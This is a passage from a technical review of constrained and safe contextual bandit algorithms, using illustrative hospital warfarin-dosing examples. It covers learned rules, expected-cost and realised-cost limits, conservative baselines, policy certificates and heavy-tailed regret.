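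|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0 | 489 | 0 | 86 | 143 |
| σ = 0.25 | 542 | 4.6 | 4,714 | 170 |
| σ = 0.5 | 734 | 212 | 4,943 | 4,151 |
| σ = 0.75 | 2,413 | 2,417 | 5,013 | 4,997 |
| σ = 1 | 22,900 | 27,654 | 5,091 | 5,114 |

For the film test, they took the 100 most active users and the 1,000 most rated films from the MovieLens dataset and filled in the missing ratings with predictions. They assigned ages to the users at random, in line with US census figures, and made up a list of forbidden genres for each age group. A film was forbidden to a user if any of its genres was on the list for the user's age group. The teaching phase used the same users as the second phase but 200 different films.

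With random teaching and σ = 0.25, the system broke the rule about once in 11,000 decisions. (The paper's text reports no errors at this setting, but its table gives 4.6.) With σ = 1, where the system ignores the rule, about half of all decisions broke it. The system had therefore learned most of the rule from examples.

Its regret at σ = 0.25 was also slightly lower than that of the agent with the exact rule, 0.222 per decision against 0.229. This difference is too small to support Balakrishnan and colleagues' claim that the learned system outperformed the mask. The masked agent doesn't use the teaching examples, so its results can differ between sets of runs only by chance, and its regret on films ranged from 0.207 to 0.229.

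The test is also easier than the task in the story about a parent and child, because the films are the contexts and the users are the actions. For each film, the system picks one of 100 users to receive it. If a horror film is forbidden to teenagers, the system can send it to an adult who likes horror, but a dosing system can't switch to a different patient.

### Warfarin: an invented rule that costs reward

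In the warfarin test, the system chose among three doses and "no dose", and earned a reward for prescribing the correct dose. Balakrishnan and colleagues added two made-up patient features, assigned them at random, and assumed that warfarin would greatly reduce the quality of life of anyone who had both, so the rule was to give these patients no dose. The rule was not based on medical knowledge, so the test measures only whether the system can learn a rule of this form.

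The agent that ignored the rule broke it about 5,100 times in 20,000 decisions, so roughly a quarter of the patients must have had both features. That agent's regret was about 0.37 per patient. The masked agent loses the whole reward for the restricted quarter and should do about as well as the other agent on the rest, so its expected regret is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.37 ≈ 0.53 per patient. Its measured regret was 0.525 to 0.528. The restriction therefore adds about 0.16 to regret per patient, which the agent can avoid only by breaking the rule.

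The paper's text reports 1,500 violations at σ = 0.25 after 50,000 teaching examples, compared with "nearly 20,000" for the other agents. The figure of 1,500 doesn't match the paper's table, which lists 2,705 violations for 50,000 examples and 1,488 for 5,000. The figure of nearly 20,000 is impossible if the rule covered only about 5,100 decisions. Even 1,500 violations would mean giving warfarin to about 29% of the patients who should not have had it.

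The full results at σ = 0.25 show an odd pattern.

| Teaching examples | Violations, Thompson teaching | Violations, random teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,488 | 211 |
| 10,000 | 765 | 180 |
| 50,000 | 2,705 | 183 |
| 75,000 | 4,752 | 164 |
| 100,000 | 4,714 | 170 |

When the teaching phase used Thompson sampling, more examples eventually made the system much worse. After 100,000 examples, it broke the rule for more than 90% of the patients it covered. Anyone monitoring the system by its regret would have mistaken this failure for an improvement. Its regret was 0.383, well below the masked agent's 0.525, but only because the violations earned rewards and the comparator does not have to follow the rule.

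One likely cause is that Thompson sampling stops proposing actions it predicts the teacher will reject. The rule applies only to patients with both features, and a linear model can't represent an "and" exactly. Suppose the four groups of patients (neither feature, only the first, only the second, both) are equally common. If the system proposes a dose equally often to each group, the best linear fit predicts a permission of 0.25 for patients with both features, when the true value is 0. If it proposes the dose to them only ε times as often as to each of the other groups, the prediction becomes 1/(1 + 3ε), which is 0.77 at ε = 0.1.

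A teaching phase with few forbidden proposals can therefore leave the system rating the forbidden dose as almost allowed. At σ = 0, the system still chooses "no dose" when that option has even a small advantage in permission. At σ = 0.25, a dose with a 60% predicted chance of being correct overcomes a permission gap of up to 0.2. This would explain why Thompson teaching did slightly better than random teaching at σ = 0 and so much worse at σ = 0.25. It also means that low regret during teaching, which Theorem 2 relies on, is a poor measure of how well the system has learned what is forbidden. Random proposals would be unacceptable if patients received the doses, but in the teaching phase the doctor only judges the proposals.

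A hospital could get firmer evidence by keeping permission out of the mixed score. It would use the permission model, without random draws, to fix a set of allowed doses for each patient, and ask doctors to check these sets for patients whose cases were not used in training. If the doctors find no forbidden dose in the sets of n randomly chosen patients, then with 95% confidence the true share of patients whose set contains one is below about 3/n. Showing that this share is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 patients without an error. The system could then run OFUL within the allowed sets. The evidence would still apply only to the population from which the checked patients were drawn.

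### Later work on learned constraints

Bandit research has mostly taken other directions since. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (2022) comes closest. It studies a system that is given the rewards and learns the constraint through queries, and only the system's final recommendation has to satisfy the constraint. This would suit a hospital that wants to choose one protocol after consulting its doctors, but it doesn't cover a system that keeps learning from patients.

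Most recent work on learned rules concerns robots and other systems that act over many steps. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines inverse constraint learning as recovering the constraint that an expert obeyed while maximising a known reward. The method needs only a record of what the expert did, with no teacher to label actions. If the expert passed over an action that would have earned more reward, a rule probably forbade it.

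This reasoning works only where breaking the rule would have led to better results. Suppose a hospital's doctors never give the high dose to patients over 80. Their records suggest a rule if the high dose would have worked better for those patients, but if the low dose works better, the doctors would have chosen it without a rule. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) combines demonstrations from several tasks that share a constraint, which helps because different tasks reward different actions. It also gives conditions under which the learned constraint keeps a system safe on a new task. But the analysis doesn't account for the errors that come from having a limited number of demonstrations, and a hospital would need to know how many are enough.

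*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) surveys other approaches. One divides all possible situations into cells and labels each as safe or unsafe, which quickly becomes impractical because 39 yes-or-no features already give about 550 billion cells. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns to assess how safe a situation is rather than trying to recover the rule. It also assesses situations the expert never visited, and experiments support it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses learning without unsafe examples, as when the records come from doctors who always followed the rule.

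Guarantees can be stronger if the system can observe harm as it works. In *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025), the system sees a cost as well as a reward after every action and aims to respect a cost limit in every round. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses the same kind of feedback to bound the total amount by which expected costs exceed the limit, even if an opponent chooses the contexts. BCTS has no such feedback. As a next step, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose letting the system query the teacher while treating patients, which would allow the permission model to keep improving.

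## Limits on harm that must hold during learning

Many bandit algorithms, unlike BCTS, observe a cost as well as a reward after every action, and must keep the cost under a limit while still learning each action's cost. In the dosing example, the reward could be 1 for a successful treatment, and the cost could be a bleeding score from 0 (none) to 1 (life-threatening).

### Four different promises

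"Keeping the cost under a limit" can mean several things. With τ as the highest acceptable cost, a hospital could ask for any of these:

- An expected-cost limit: in every round, the expected cost of the chosen action is at most τ.
- A realised-cost limit: in every round, the cost that actually occurs is at most τ with a stated probability, such as 99%.
- A budget: the costs of all rounds add up to no more than a fixed total.
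- A baseline guarantee: at every point, the total expected reward so far is at least a stated share of what a baseline policy, such as current practice, would have earned.

The table shows invented figures for ten patients. Suppose τ is 0.3, the budget is 3, and the baseline policy has an expected reward of 0.6 per patient. The hospital allows the system to fall 5% short of the baseline, so the total reward must be at least 0.57 times the number of patients so far.

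| Patient | Expected cost | Realised cost | Expected reward | Total reward so far | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.85 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.99 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 4.56 |
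| 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 5.13 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 5.70 |
| Total | 1.90 | 2.22 | 6.9 | | |

No expected cost was above 0.25, so the system kept the expected-cost limit. It also stayed within the budget. But patients 4 and 7 had bleeding scores well above 0.3. If every patient had at most a 1% chance of exceeding 0.3, two or more of the ten would do so at most 0.4% of the time. The system therefore almost certainly broke a 99% realised-cost limit, though ten outcomes can't prove it.

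It also broke the baseline guarantee after patients 2 and 3, although it finished 0.9 successes ahead of the baseline's total of 6. The budget is the most permissive of the four guarantees in this example. It would have held even if patient 10 had scored 0.95, close to the worst possible outcome.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, enforce the expected-cost limit with an extension of OFUL called LC-LUCB. ("Stage-wise" means that the limit applies to every round separately.) They assume that expected reward and expected cost are both linear in an action's features, each with its own unknown weights. The system must start with one action whose expected cost c₀ is known and below τ. In each round, LC-LUCB

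1. estimates both lists of weights by least squares and draws a confidence ellipsoid around each, as OFUL does for rewards;
2. calculates an upper estimate of every action's cost, which is the predicted cost plus its confidence width;
3. discards every action whose upper estimate is above τ;
4. takes the remaining action with the highest optimistic reward, and observes its reward and cost.

Suppose τ is 0.3 and the low dose is known to have an expected cost of 0.1. If the system predicts a cost of 0.2 for the medium dose, with a width of 0.15 on either side, the upper estimate is 0.35 and the system cannot give that dose. Once more data have narrowed the width to 0.08, the upper estimate is 0.28 and the medium dose becomes available. The known safe action always remains in the set, so the system always has an action it can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid for costs contains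 the true weights at all times, and in that case no action the system takes breaks the limit.

The system has to reduce the width for the medium dose without giving that dose. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore require that whenever an action is available, every mixture of it with the safe action is available too. A dose that the hospital can adjust continuously could meet this condition. If the system knows only that the high dose's expected cost is at most 1, it can move 22% of the way from the low dose to the high one, because the expected cost is then at most 0.78 × 0.1 + 0.22 × 1, just under the limit of 0.3. In a linear model, results at this slightly higher dose also improve the estimate for the high dose, so the next step can be larger.

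The three doses in the earlier OFUL example don't meet the condition. Each dose has its own 39 weights, so treating patients with the low dose reveals nothing about the other two. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that no system can learn in this situation while staying within the expected-cost limit. To do both, a system has to use a model in which the doses share weights.

They also propose algorithms for a weaker limit, which applies to the cost averaged over the system's own random choice. These algorithms work even for unrelated actions, but the limit is much less protective. Suppose the limit is 0.3, the safe dose has an expected cost of 0.1, and another dose has an expected cost of 0.9. A system that gives the second dose with probability 1/4 meets the limit, because its average expected cost is 0.3, but a quarter of the patients receive a dose with three times the acceptable expected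 cost.

### Why the safe action needs a margin

Regret here is measured against the best action whose true expected cost is at most τ. OFUL's proof requires that action to be among the system's options, but LC-LUCB may have discarded it as too uncertain, so the proof does not carry over directly. Pacchiano and colleagues solve this by multiplying every reward width by a factor m, which makes the system more optimistic about rewards.

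Let r₀ be the safe action's expected reward and w the confidence width for the best action's cost. The best action's true cost is at most τ, so its predicted cost is at most τ + w and its upper estimate at most τ + 2w. Now consider an action that lies a fraction γ of the way from the safe action to the best one. Its upper estimate is at most c₀ + γ(τ + 2w − c₀), so the system can take it if

γ = (τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + 2w).

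This mixture earns less than the best action, by at most (1 − γ)(1 − r₀). The larger reward widths raise its optimistic value to at least (m − 1)γw above its true value. To make up for the lower reward, m must satisfy

(m − 1)γw ≥ (1 − γ)(1 − r₀).

Since (1 − γ)/γ equals 2w/(τ − c₀), the width w cancels, and it is enough to set

m = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

The action that LC-LUCB takes then always looks at least as good as the best safe action really is, and the rest of OFUL's argument applies with the widths multiplied by m. Ignoring logarithms, regret is of order

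(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√T.

The safe action's margin below the threshold is τ − c₀. The next table shows the effect of this margin for a shared model with 39 weights and a safe action with an expected reward of 0.6. The other constants are the same as in the OFUL example.

| Cost of the safe action | Margin below τ = 0.3 | Factor m | Patients before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
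| 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 | 6.4 million |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 | 24 million |
| 0.28 | 0.02 | 41 | 690 million |

As with OFUL, these numbers are so large that the regret bound gives a hospital using LC-LUCB practically no guarantee about how quickly treatment improves. The expected-cost limit is still a useful guarantee about harm because it applies from the first patient.

Part of the penalty for a small margin is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, every algorithm has regret of at least (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²) on some problem. With r₀ = 0.6, this is about 48 lost successes for a margin of 0.02 and 4,800 for a margin of 0.002. Intuitively, a system with a small margin can make only small changes to the safe action, and detecting an effect of that size takes on the order of 1/(τ − c₀)² patients. It is an open question whether the square is the best possible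 dependence on the margin.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the algorithm. If a hospital knows only its current treatment to be safe and sets τ equal to that treatment's expected harm, the margin is zero and LC-LUCB's guarantee no longer applies. Requiring that a new system never expose anyone to more expected harm than current practice can therefore prevent the system from learning at all.

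In simulations with ten unknown weights and thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB stayed within the limit and had lower regret than an earlier method based on Thompson sampling. Learning was slowest at the lowest threshold. The simulations used artificial data, and the results are averages over only ten runs.

### When safe actions reveal too little

Every algorithm needs information that carries over from one action to another. Sridharan and Yoo (2025), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove a version of this result for any class of possible cost functions.

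In each round, the algorithm uses the data so far to form two sets of actions. The pessimistic set contains the actions that are safe under every cost function still compatible with the data, and the optimistic set contains those that are safe under at least one. A system that must not break the limit has to choose from the pessimistic set, but the best safe action may lie outside it.

Sridharan and Yoo then compare the extra loss from staying inside the pessimistic set with how much the chosen action can reveal about the unknown costs. A large extra loss is acceptable for a while if the system learns enough to enlarge the pessimistic set. But if the extra loss, averaged over a long horizon, remains too large for the information gained, no algorithm that keeps the limit in every round with high probability can have sublinear regret.

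The proof shows that the system gets stuck in a set of actions. The paper's earlier version, *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024), lists the three properties of this set:

1. All its actions are safe.
2. Even exact knowledge of their costs cannot show that any other action is safe, because some cost function in the class fits this knowledge and makes that action unsafe.
3. The best action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least some amount c.

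The system can't leave the set without risking a violation, so its regret is at least cT. This holds even if the system knows from the start how good every action is, because it still lacks proof that the actions outside the set are safe.

Suppose "no dose" is the only option that a hospital knows to be safe, and its model has separate weights for each dose. Without treatment, 10% of patients do well, while 60% would do well on the low dose. The low dose is also safe, but data from untreated patients can never show this because the doses share no weights. A system that obeys the limit on harm therefore never gives the low dose, and loses 0.5 expected successes per patient, or 5,000 over 10,000 patients.

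Sridharan and Yoo show that learning is possible with a finite list of actions if, whenever any action's safety is in doubt, the cost functions not yet ruled out differ by some fixed amount on the cost of at least one certainly safe action. The system can then take that action until it has ruled out some of those functions. For example, if one unknown sensitivity determined a group's bleeding scores at both the low and the medium dose, results from the low dose would gradually show whether the medium dose is safe.

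If a hospital's safe actions don't provide this information, the hospital has to get it elsewhere, for instance from a dose-finding trial. Otherwise it has to accept either a weaker guarantee or a system that never improves.

### Expected harm and the harm a patient suffers

The limit can also apply to the reward, so that no patient's expected outcome falls far below that of a known treatment. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) studies this case without patient features. Its SEGE algorithm explores by mixing a small amount of a random action into one estimated to be safe. Once it has enough data, it switches to the action with the highest estimated reward, provided the lower confidence bound on that reward is above the minimum allowed. Expected regret is at most of order √T log T.

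In the simulation, the baseline action had an expected reward of 2.24, and the threshold was 80% of this, or about 1.79. No two actions could differ in expected reward by more than 2. Replacing 22.4% of a safe action with anything else could therefore lower its expected reward by at most 0.448, exactly the difference between the baseline and the threshold. SEGE did not fall below the threshold in any of 250 runs, which isn't surprising because it had correct values for the noise and the size of the weights.

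Khezeli and Bitar motivate the threshold with clinical trials, where it would be unethical to give a treatment that may make a patient worse. They describe the constraint as a requirement on a patient's response, but it limits only the expected response. Noise in their simulation had a standard deviation of 1, so about 33% of individual outcomes would have been below the threshold even if the system had given every patient the baseline treatment.

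Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the realised cost instead. In their model, the system chooses a dose, and a known curve converts it into a strength s between 0 and 1. The cost is then

s × (c(x) + noise),

where c(x) is the expected cost of the full dose for patient x. A stronger dose therefore has both a higher expected cost and a less predictable one. If κ is the sub-Gaussian constant of the noise, the realised cost is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

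s × (c(x) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Since c(x) is unknown, the algorithm uses an upper estimate from a confidence ellipsoid, as LC-LUCB does. It needs no separate safe action to start from, because a strength of zero has zero cost in this model. Dividing an observed cost by s gives c(x) plus noise, so trying any strength above zero provides information about all the others. The model therefore avoids the trap in Sridharan and Yoo's theorem, but only if the assumed curve is right for every patient.

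Suppose the full dose has an expected cost of 0.4 for some patient, κ is 0.2, τ is 0.3, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2. An expected-cost limit allows a strength of 0.75, at which half of such patients would exceed the threshold. A 99% limit on the realised cost allows a strength of only 0.298. At that strength, the true chance of exceeding the threshold is about 0.12% rather than 1%, because the formula has to cover all noise distributions with the same κ. Before any data arrive, the system would have to assume the highest possible value of c(x), which gives a starting strength of 0.187 if that value is 1.

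The guarantee applies to each round separately. With δ = 1%, an average of up to 100 in 10,000 patients could exceed the threshold. To have a 99% chance that none of them does, the hospital would have to set δ to one in a million, which would lower the strength for the same patient from 0.298 to 0.207. In either case, the estimate of c(x) also has a small probability of being wrong.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's synthetic experiments, the realised cost exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds under their algorithm. Under an algorithm that limited only the expected cost, it exceeded the threshold in 13% of rounds at the highest threshold and 24% at the lowest. This did not violate that algorithm's guarantee, which covers only the expected cost. The comparison shows how much the effects of the two guarantees can differ, but the data came from the model that Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm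 assumes. Their experiments with real data used batteries, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the cost, and they leave a clinical study for future work.

Their regret bound is of order (1 + B/τ) d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper limit on the size of c(x). The probability δ doesn't appear in the bound because the comparator has to respect the same realised-cost limit. When a smaller δ leads to weaker doses, the benefit patients lose is therefore a loss from the restriction and doesn't count as regret.

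### Budgets and long-term limits

In a knapsack bandit, each action uses a random amount of a shared budget, such as money or a scarce drug, and the system tries to earn as much reward as it can before the budget runs out. Pacchiano and colleagues note that the actions available in a round therefore depend on how much the system has already spent. To guarantee that it stays within the budget, the system must stop taking actions that use the budget once the next one could exceed what remains, so it also needs an action that uses none.

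A related approach lets the system exceed the limit in some rounds, as long as the average excess tends to zero. Sridharan and Yoo show that this is much easier than keeping the limit in every round. The system can take any action whose lower cost estimate is acceptable (the optimistic set). If the action breaks the limit, the excess is at most the gap between its lower and upper estimates. For linear costs, the sum of these gaps grows only like √T, ignoring logarithms, for the same reason as in OFUL's proof. The system needs no safe action to start from and can't get stuck, because it can try actions that might be unsafe.

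Suppose the total excess is at most 2√T. With τ = 0.3 and 10,000 patients, the hospital's target is a total bleeding score of 3,000, and the system may exceed it by 200, or 0.02 per patient. But this calculation offsets scores above τ against scores below it, so two patients with an expected score of 0.1 make up for one with 0.7. That may be reasonable for a drug budget, where one patient's savings can pay for another's treatment, but a patient with a serious bleed gains nothing from other patients' low scores.

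### Staying close to a baseline

Conservative bandits provide the baseline guarantee by checking, before each decision, whether they could still meet it if the proposed action turned out badly. If not, they follow the baseline policy. According to *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025), Wu and colleagues studied conservative bandits without contexts in 2016, and Kazerouni and colleagues extended the work to linear contextual bandits in 2017.

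With a baseline reward of 0.6 and a 5% allowance, each patient adds 0.03 to the amount the system may lose. An untested dose might have an expected reward of zero, a loss of 0.6 relative to the baseline. The system can therefore run one such trial every 20 patients. After 19 patients on the baseline and one failed trial, its total reward is 19 × 0.6 = 11.4, which equals the required 20 × 0.57.

If a new dose turns out to work better than the baseline, its gains increase the allowance and the system can explore faster. Unused allowance also accumulates. After 2,000 patients on the baseline, the system has 1,200 expected successes, which is enough to satisfy the guarantee for 2,105 patients, so it could give the next 105 patients a useless treatment and still meet the guarantee.

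Khezeli and Bitar ran Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm, CLUCB, on the simulated problem described above. Early in learning, CLUCB took actions whose expected reward was below the threshold that SEGE met in every round. This was consistent with CLUCB's guarantee, which covers only the running total. Its regret was also lower than SEGE's at first, because it could explore more aggressively. A system that keeps every round's expected reward above 95% of the baseline also satisfies the 5% guarantee for the total, but a system that satisfies the guarantee for the total can still fall below 95% in individual rounds.

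Deb and colleagues extend conservative bandits to nonlinear models, including neural networks. Their algorithm, C-SquareCB, draws a proposed action using SquareCB's probabilities, then checks it against the guarantee. They work with losses instead of rewards and require the total loss to stay within 1 + α times the baseline's, so the allowance is a percentage of the baseline's loss rather than its reward. If the loss is 1 for a failed treatment and 0 for a success, a baseline that succeeds 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.4. A 5% allowance is then 0.02 per patient, and the system can give a useless treatment to only one patient in 30.

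For a general model, there is no simple confidence width for each action. C-SquareCB therefore adds up its predicted costs for all exploratory rounds and includes a safety margin of

16 √(n(E + ln(4/δ))),

where n is the number of earlier exploratory rounds and E, which is at least 1, limits the regression method's excess error. With n = 1 and δ = 0.05, this margin is at least 37. If the predicted costs are close to the baseline's, the system needs about 1,860 patients to accumulate that much allowance before it can explore a second time. The simple calculation of one trial every 30 patients is therefore far more generous than the condition that the proof uses. (As printed, the margin is zero before the first exploratory round, so it can't protect that patient from a prediction that is too low. Counting the proposed action in n would fix this.)

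The regret bound has two parts. One is SquareCB's usual bound of order √(KTE), and the other accounts for the rounds in which the system has to follow the baseline:

K(E + ln(8/δ)) / (αy(Δ + αy)), up to a constant.

Here y is a lower limit on the baseline's cost, and Δ is the smallest amount by which the baseline's expected cost exceeds that of the best action. With α = 0.05 and y = 0.4, the fraction 1/(αy(Δ + αy)) is about 417 if Δ is 0.1 and 2,500 if Δ is zero. For neural networks, E grows like log T, so both parts are sublinear. The system eventually explores enough to learn, but this can take a very long time if the allowance is small.

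### What each promise requires beforehand

All these guarantees depend on information that the hospital must have before it treats the first patient.

| Promise | Required beforehand |
|---|---|
| Expected-cost limit | A safe action with a margin below τ; a model that links its cost to the costs of other actions; upper limits on the noise and on the size of the weights |
| Realised-cost limit (Dragazis and Pacchiano) | The curve that converts doses into strengths; the noise constant; upper limits on the weights and on patients' features; assurance that a zero dose has zero cost |
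| Budget | The total budget; the highest possible cost of one action; a cost-free action for when the budget runs low |
| Baseline guarantee | The baseline's expected reward or cost for every patient, or an unbiased estimate of it; a model class that contains the true reward or cost function |

Some of these requirements are easier to meet than others. A hospital with years of records may be able to estimate the results of current practice quite well. LC-LUCB can also estimate the safe action's reward and cost by taking it repeatedly at the start, though this adds regret that grows with the inverse square of the margin.

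A zero dose is harmless only if harm is defined narrowly. Withholding a blood thinner avoids bleeding from the drug but may lead to a stroke. If strokes count as harm, a zero dose may itself exceed the threshold, and the hospital has to find another safe starting point.

The model that links the doses is the hardest requirement to verify. The system uses it to assess a higher dose before any patient has received that dose, and the best data for testing the model would be the outcomes of the patients the limit is meant to protect.

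## What a total or an average hides

A hospital that can't meet the requirements for a limit on each patient's expected harm may have only a regret bound to rely on. A patient's loss is the expected reward of the best dose for that patient minus the expected reward of the dose the system gave. No loss is negative, so if the losses add up to at most R, at most R/e patients can have a loss of e or more.

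With R = 200, 10,000 patients and e = 0.5, up to 400 patients could each receive a dose whose chance of success is at least 50 percentage points below the best one's. The bound doesn't show who they are or when they will arrive. They could be the first 400 patients, the last 400, or everyone over 80. The table repeats the calculation for the earlier illustrative bound of 2√T.

| Patients (T) | Bound on total regret | Patients who could each lose 0.5 or more | Share of all patients |
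|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 400 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0.4% |

Some proofs give a much tighter limit on the number of badly treated patients. OFUL's proof first limits the sum of the squared losses, then converts this into a limit on the plain sum. If that proof had produced the figure of 200, the squared losses would add up to at most 200²/10,000 = 4, and at most 4/0.5² = 16 patients could lose 0.5 or more. A hospital should therefore ask for the proof's intermediate steps as well as its final bound. In the realistic example with 117 weights, however, the same calculation gives a limit of 3.4 million badly treated patients, which is useless because there are only 20,000 patients.

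### A certificate for the next decision

Even a limit of 16 doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust the system with the patient who has just come in. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the algorithm output two certificates after it has seen the patient and before it acts. The return certificate is an interval that contains the expected reward of the planned treatment, and the optimality certificate is an upper limit on the loss. The paper's algorithms handle courses of treatment with several steps, and a single dosing decision is the one-step case.

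OFUL already calculates everything required for these certificates. For the chosen dose, the return certificate is the interval given by the predicted reward plus or minus the confidence width. The central inequality in OFUL's regret proof bounds the loss by two widths, so the length of this interval is the optimality certificate.

In the earlier example, the system predicted a 60% chance of success for the medium dose, give or take 5 points, and 50% for the high dose, give or take 20. It chose the high dose, so the return certificate is 30% to 70% and the optimality certificate is 40 points. If the hospital requires at least a 50% chance of success, a doctor would step in and could give the medium dose, which has a lower limit of 55%.

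Certificates that always ran from 0% to 100% would be valid but useless. Dann and colleagues therefore also require a limit on the sum of the optimality certificates, or on how many of them can exceed any given threshold. A limit on the sum is automatically a regret bound, since each certificate is at least as large as the loss. OFUL meets this requirement because its regret proof adds up the certificates, 2ρw.

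The certificates are informative only when those widths are small. With 117 weights and evenly spread data, 2ρw is still about 2 after 20,000 patients, so the certificate would not rule out any loss between 0 and 1. If the system ignored patients' features and learned one success rate per dose, with the same constants, the certificate would be about 0.23 after 1,000 patients on each dose and 0.09 after 6,667. Those certificates would be useful to the hospital, but they would only support the claim that a dose works well on average.

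Giving the medium dose instead of the high one also prevents the system from learning about the high dose, just as it learns nothing about a forbidden dose that a program replaces after OFUL has chosen. If doctors always intervene, the high dose's width never shrinks, and OFUL's regret bound no longer describes the treatment patients get.

Certificates are most useful for noticing that the patients have changed. Dann and colleagues simulated a problem with 10 situations, 40 actions and five steps per episode, and changed the distribution of contexts halfway through four million episodes. The true losses and the certificates both jumped, and the correlation between them was 0.94, although the algorithm never saw the true losses. The test was favourable because the simulated rewards followed the model that the algorithm assumed. The certificates also cover only expected reward. Dann and colleagues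 leave certificates for the risk of a very bad outcome to future work.

### Unlucky runs

All the certificates can fail together if the true weights fall outside the confidence set. More generally, the same algorithm can do well in one run and badly in another, and expected regret averages over these runs. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study this variation in bandits without contexts, for algorithms whose expected regret attains Lai and Robbins's lower bound and so is as low as possible in the long run. For normally distributed rewards, among others, regret has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x is roughly 1/x for x up to values proportional to T. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves constant factors open.

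Large regret arises when the best action does badly at first and the algorithm stops trying it. Suppose the low dose works for 70% of patients, the medium dose works for 60%, and the system uses KL-UCB, one of the algorithms Fan and Glynn cover. In round t, KL-UCB gives a dose that has failed n times in a row an optimistic value of roughly 1 − t^(−1/n), the highest success rate at which such a streak would still have a probability of 1/t. After ten straight failures, the low dose's optimistic value is still only 0.60 by the 10,000th patient. The medium dose's value stays above that, so the system keeps giving the medium dose.

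The probability of ten straight failures is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If that happens, nearly all 10,000 patients get the worse dose, and there are about 1,000 fewer successes. Yet this possibility adds only 0.006 to the expected regret, compared with Lai and Robbins's lower bound of 41.

With success-or-failure outcomes, the probability of losing an amount proportional to T falls like T^(−1.31). With normally distributed rewards, it falls more slowly, only like 1/T, because a single extremely low reading can have the same effect as ten failures. A loss close to T with a probability close to 1/T adds about 1 to expected regret, however large T is. An engineer who tunes an algorithm by its average regret therefore has almost no reason to prevent such runs. Average squared regret does reveal them, because it grows at least roughly in proportion to T.

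The risk is much higher than six in a million if the hospital divides its 10,000 patients into 100 groups and runs a separate bandit for each. A group of 100 patients will hardly ever get its better dose after five straight failures, which have a probability of 0.24%. The chance that this happens to at least one group is about 22%.

Ordinary monitoring could easily miss this. Fan and Glynn prove that when regret is large, the inferior actions' records almost always look normal. In the example, the medium dose would work for 60% of patients, as expected. The only visible sign would be a short, bad record for the low dose, which a truly poor action would also have.

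### Buying protection with more exploration

The obvious remedy is to try each dose more often before giving up on it. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b changes the tail from roughly 1/x to 1/x^(1+b) or lighter. In the dosing example, doubling exploration would raise the number of straight failures needed to mislead the system from about 10 to about 20. The probability of 20 straight failures is about 3.5 in 100 billion, but expected regret would rise from about 41 to 82.

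Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, call an algorithm light-tailed if the probability of regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as exp(−T^β) for some positive β. They prove that an algorithm cannot be light-tailed if its expected regret grows more slowly than every power of T on each fixed problem. But a light-tailed algorithm can still achieve the best worst-case rate of √T, up to logarithmic factors.

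Their design changes the margin that UCB adds to a dose's average. For a dose with n patients so far, the standard margin is σ√(η ln T/n), where η is a tuning parameter, and the new one is σ√(ηT ln T)/n. With σ = 1/2, η = 1 and T = 10,000, the margins are:

| Patients on the dose (n) | Standard margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 15.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

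Ten early failures can't outweigh a margin of 15.2, so the system keeps trying the dose. The margin then shrinks faster than the standard one, which limits later exploration. With K actions, T rounds and a suitably scaled margin, once x is well above the expected regret, the probability that regret exceeds x is at most of order exp(−x/√(KT)), up to constants in the exponent.

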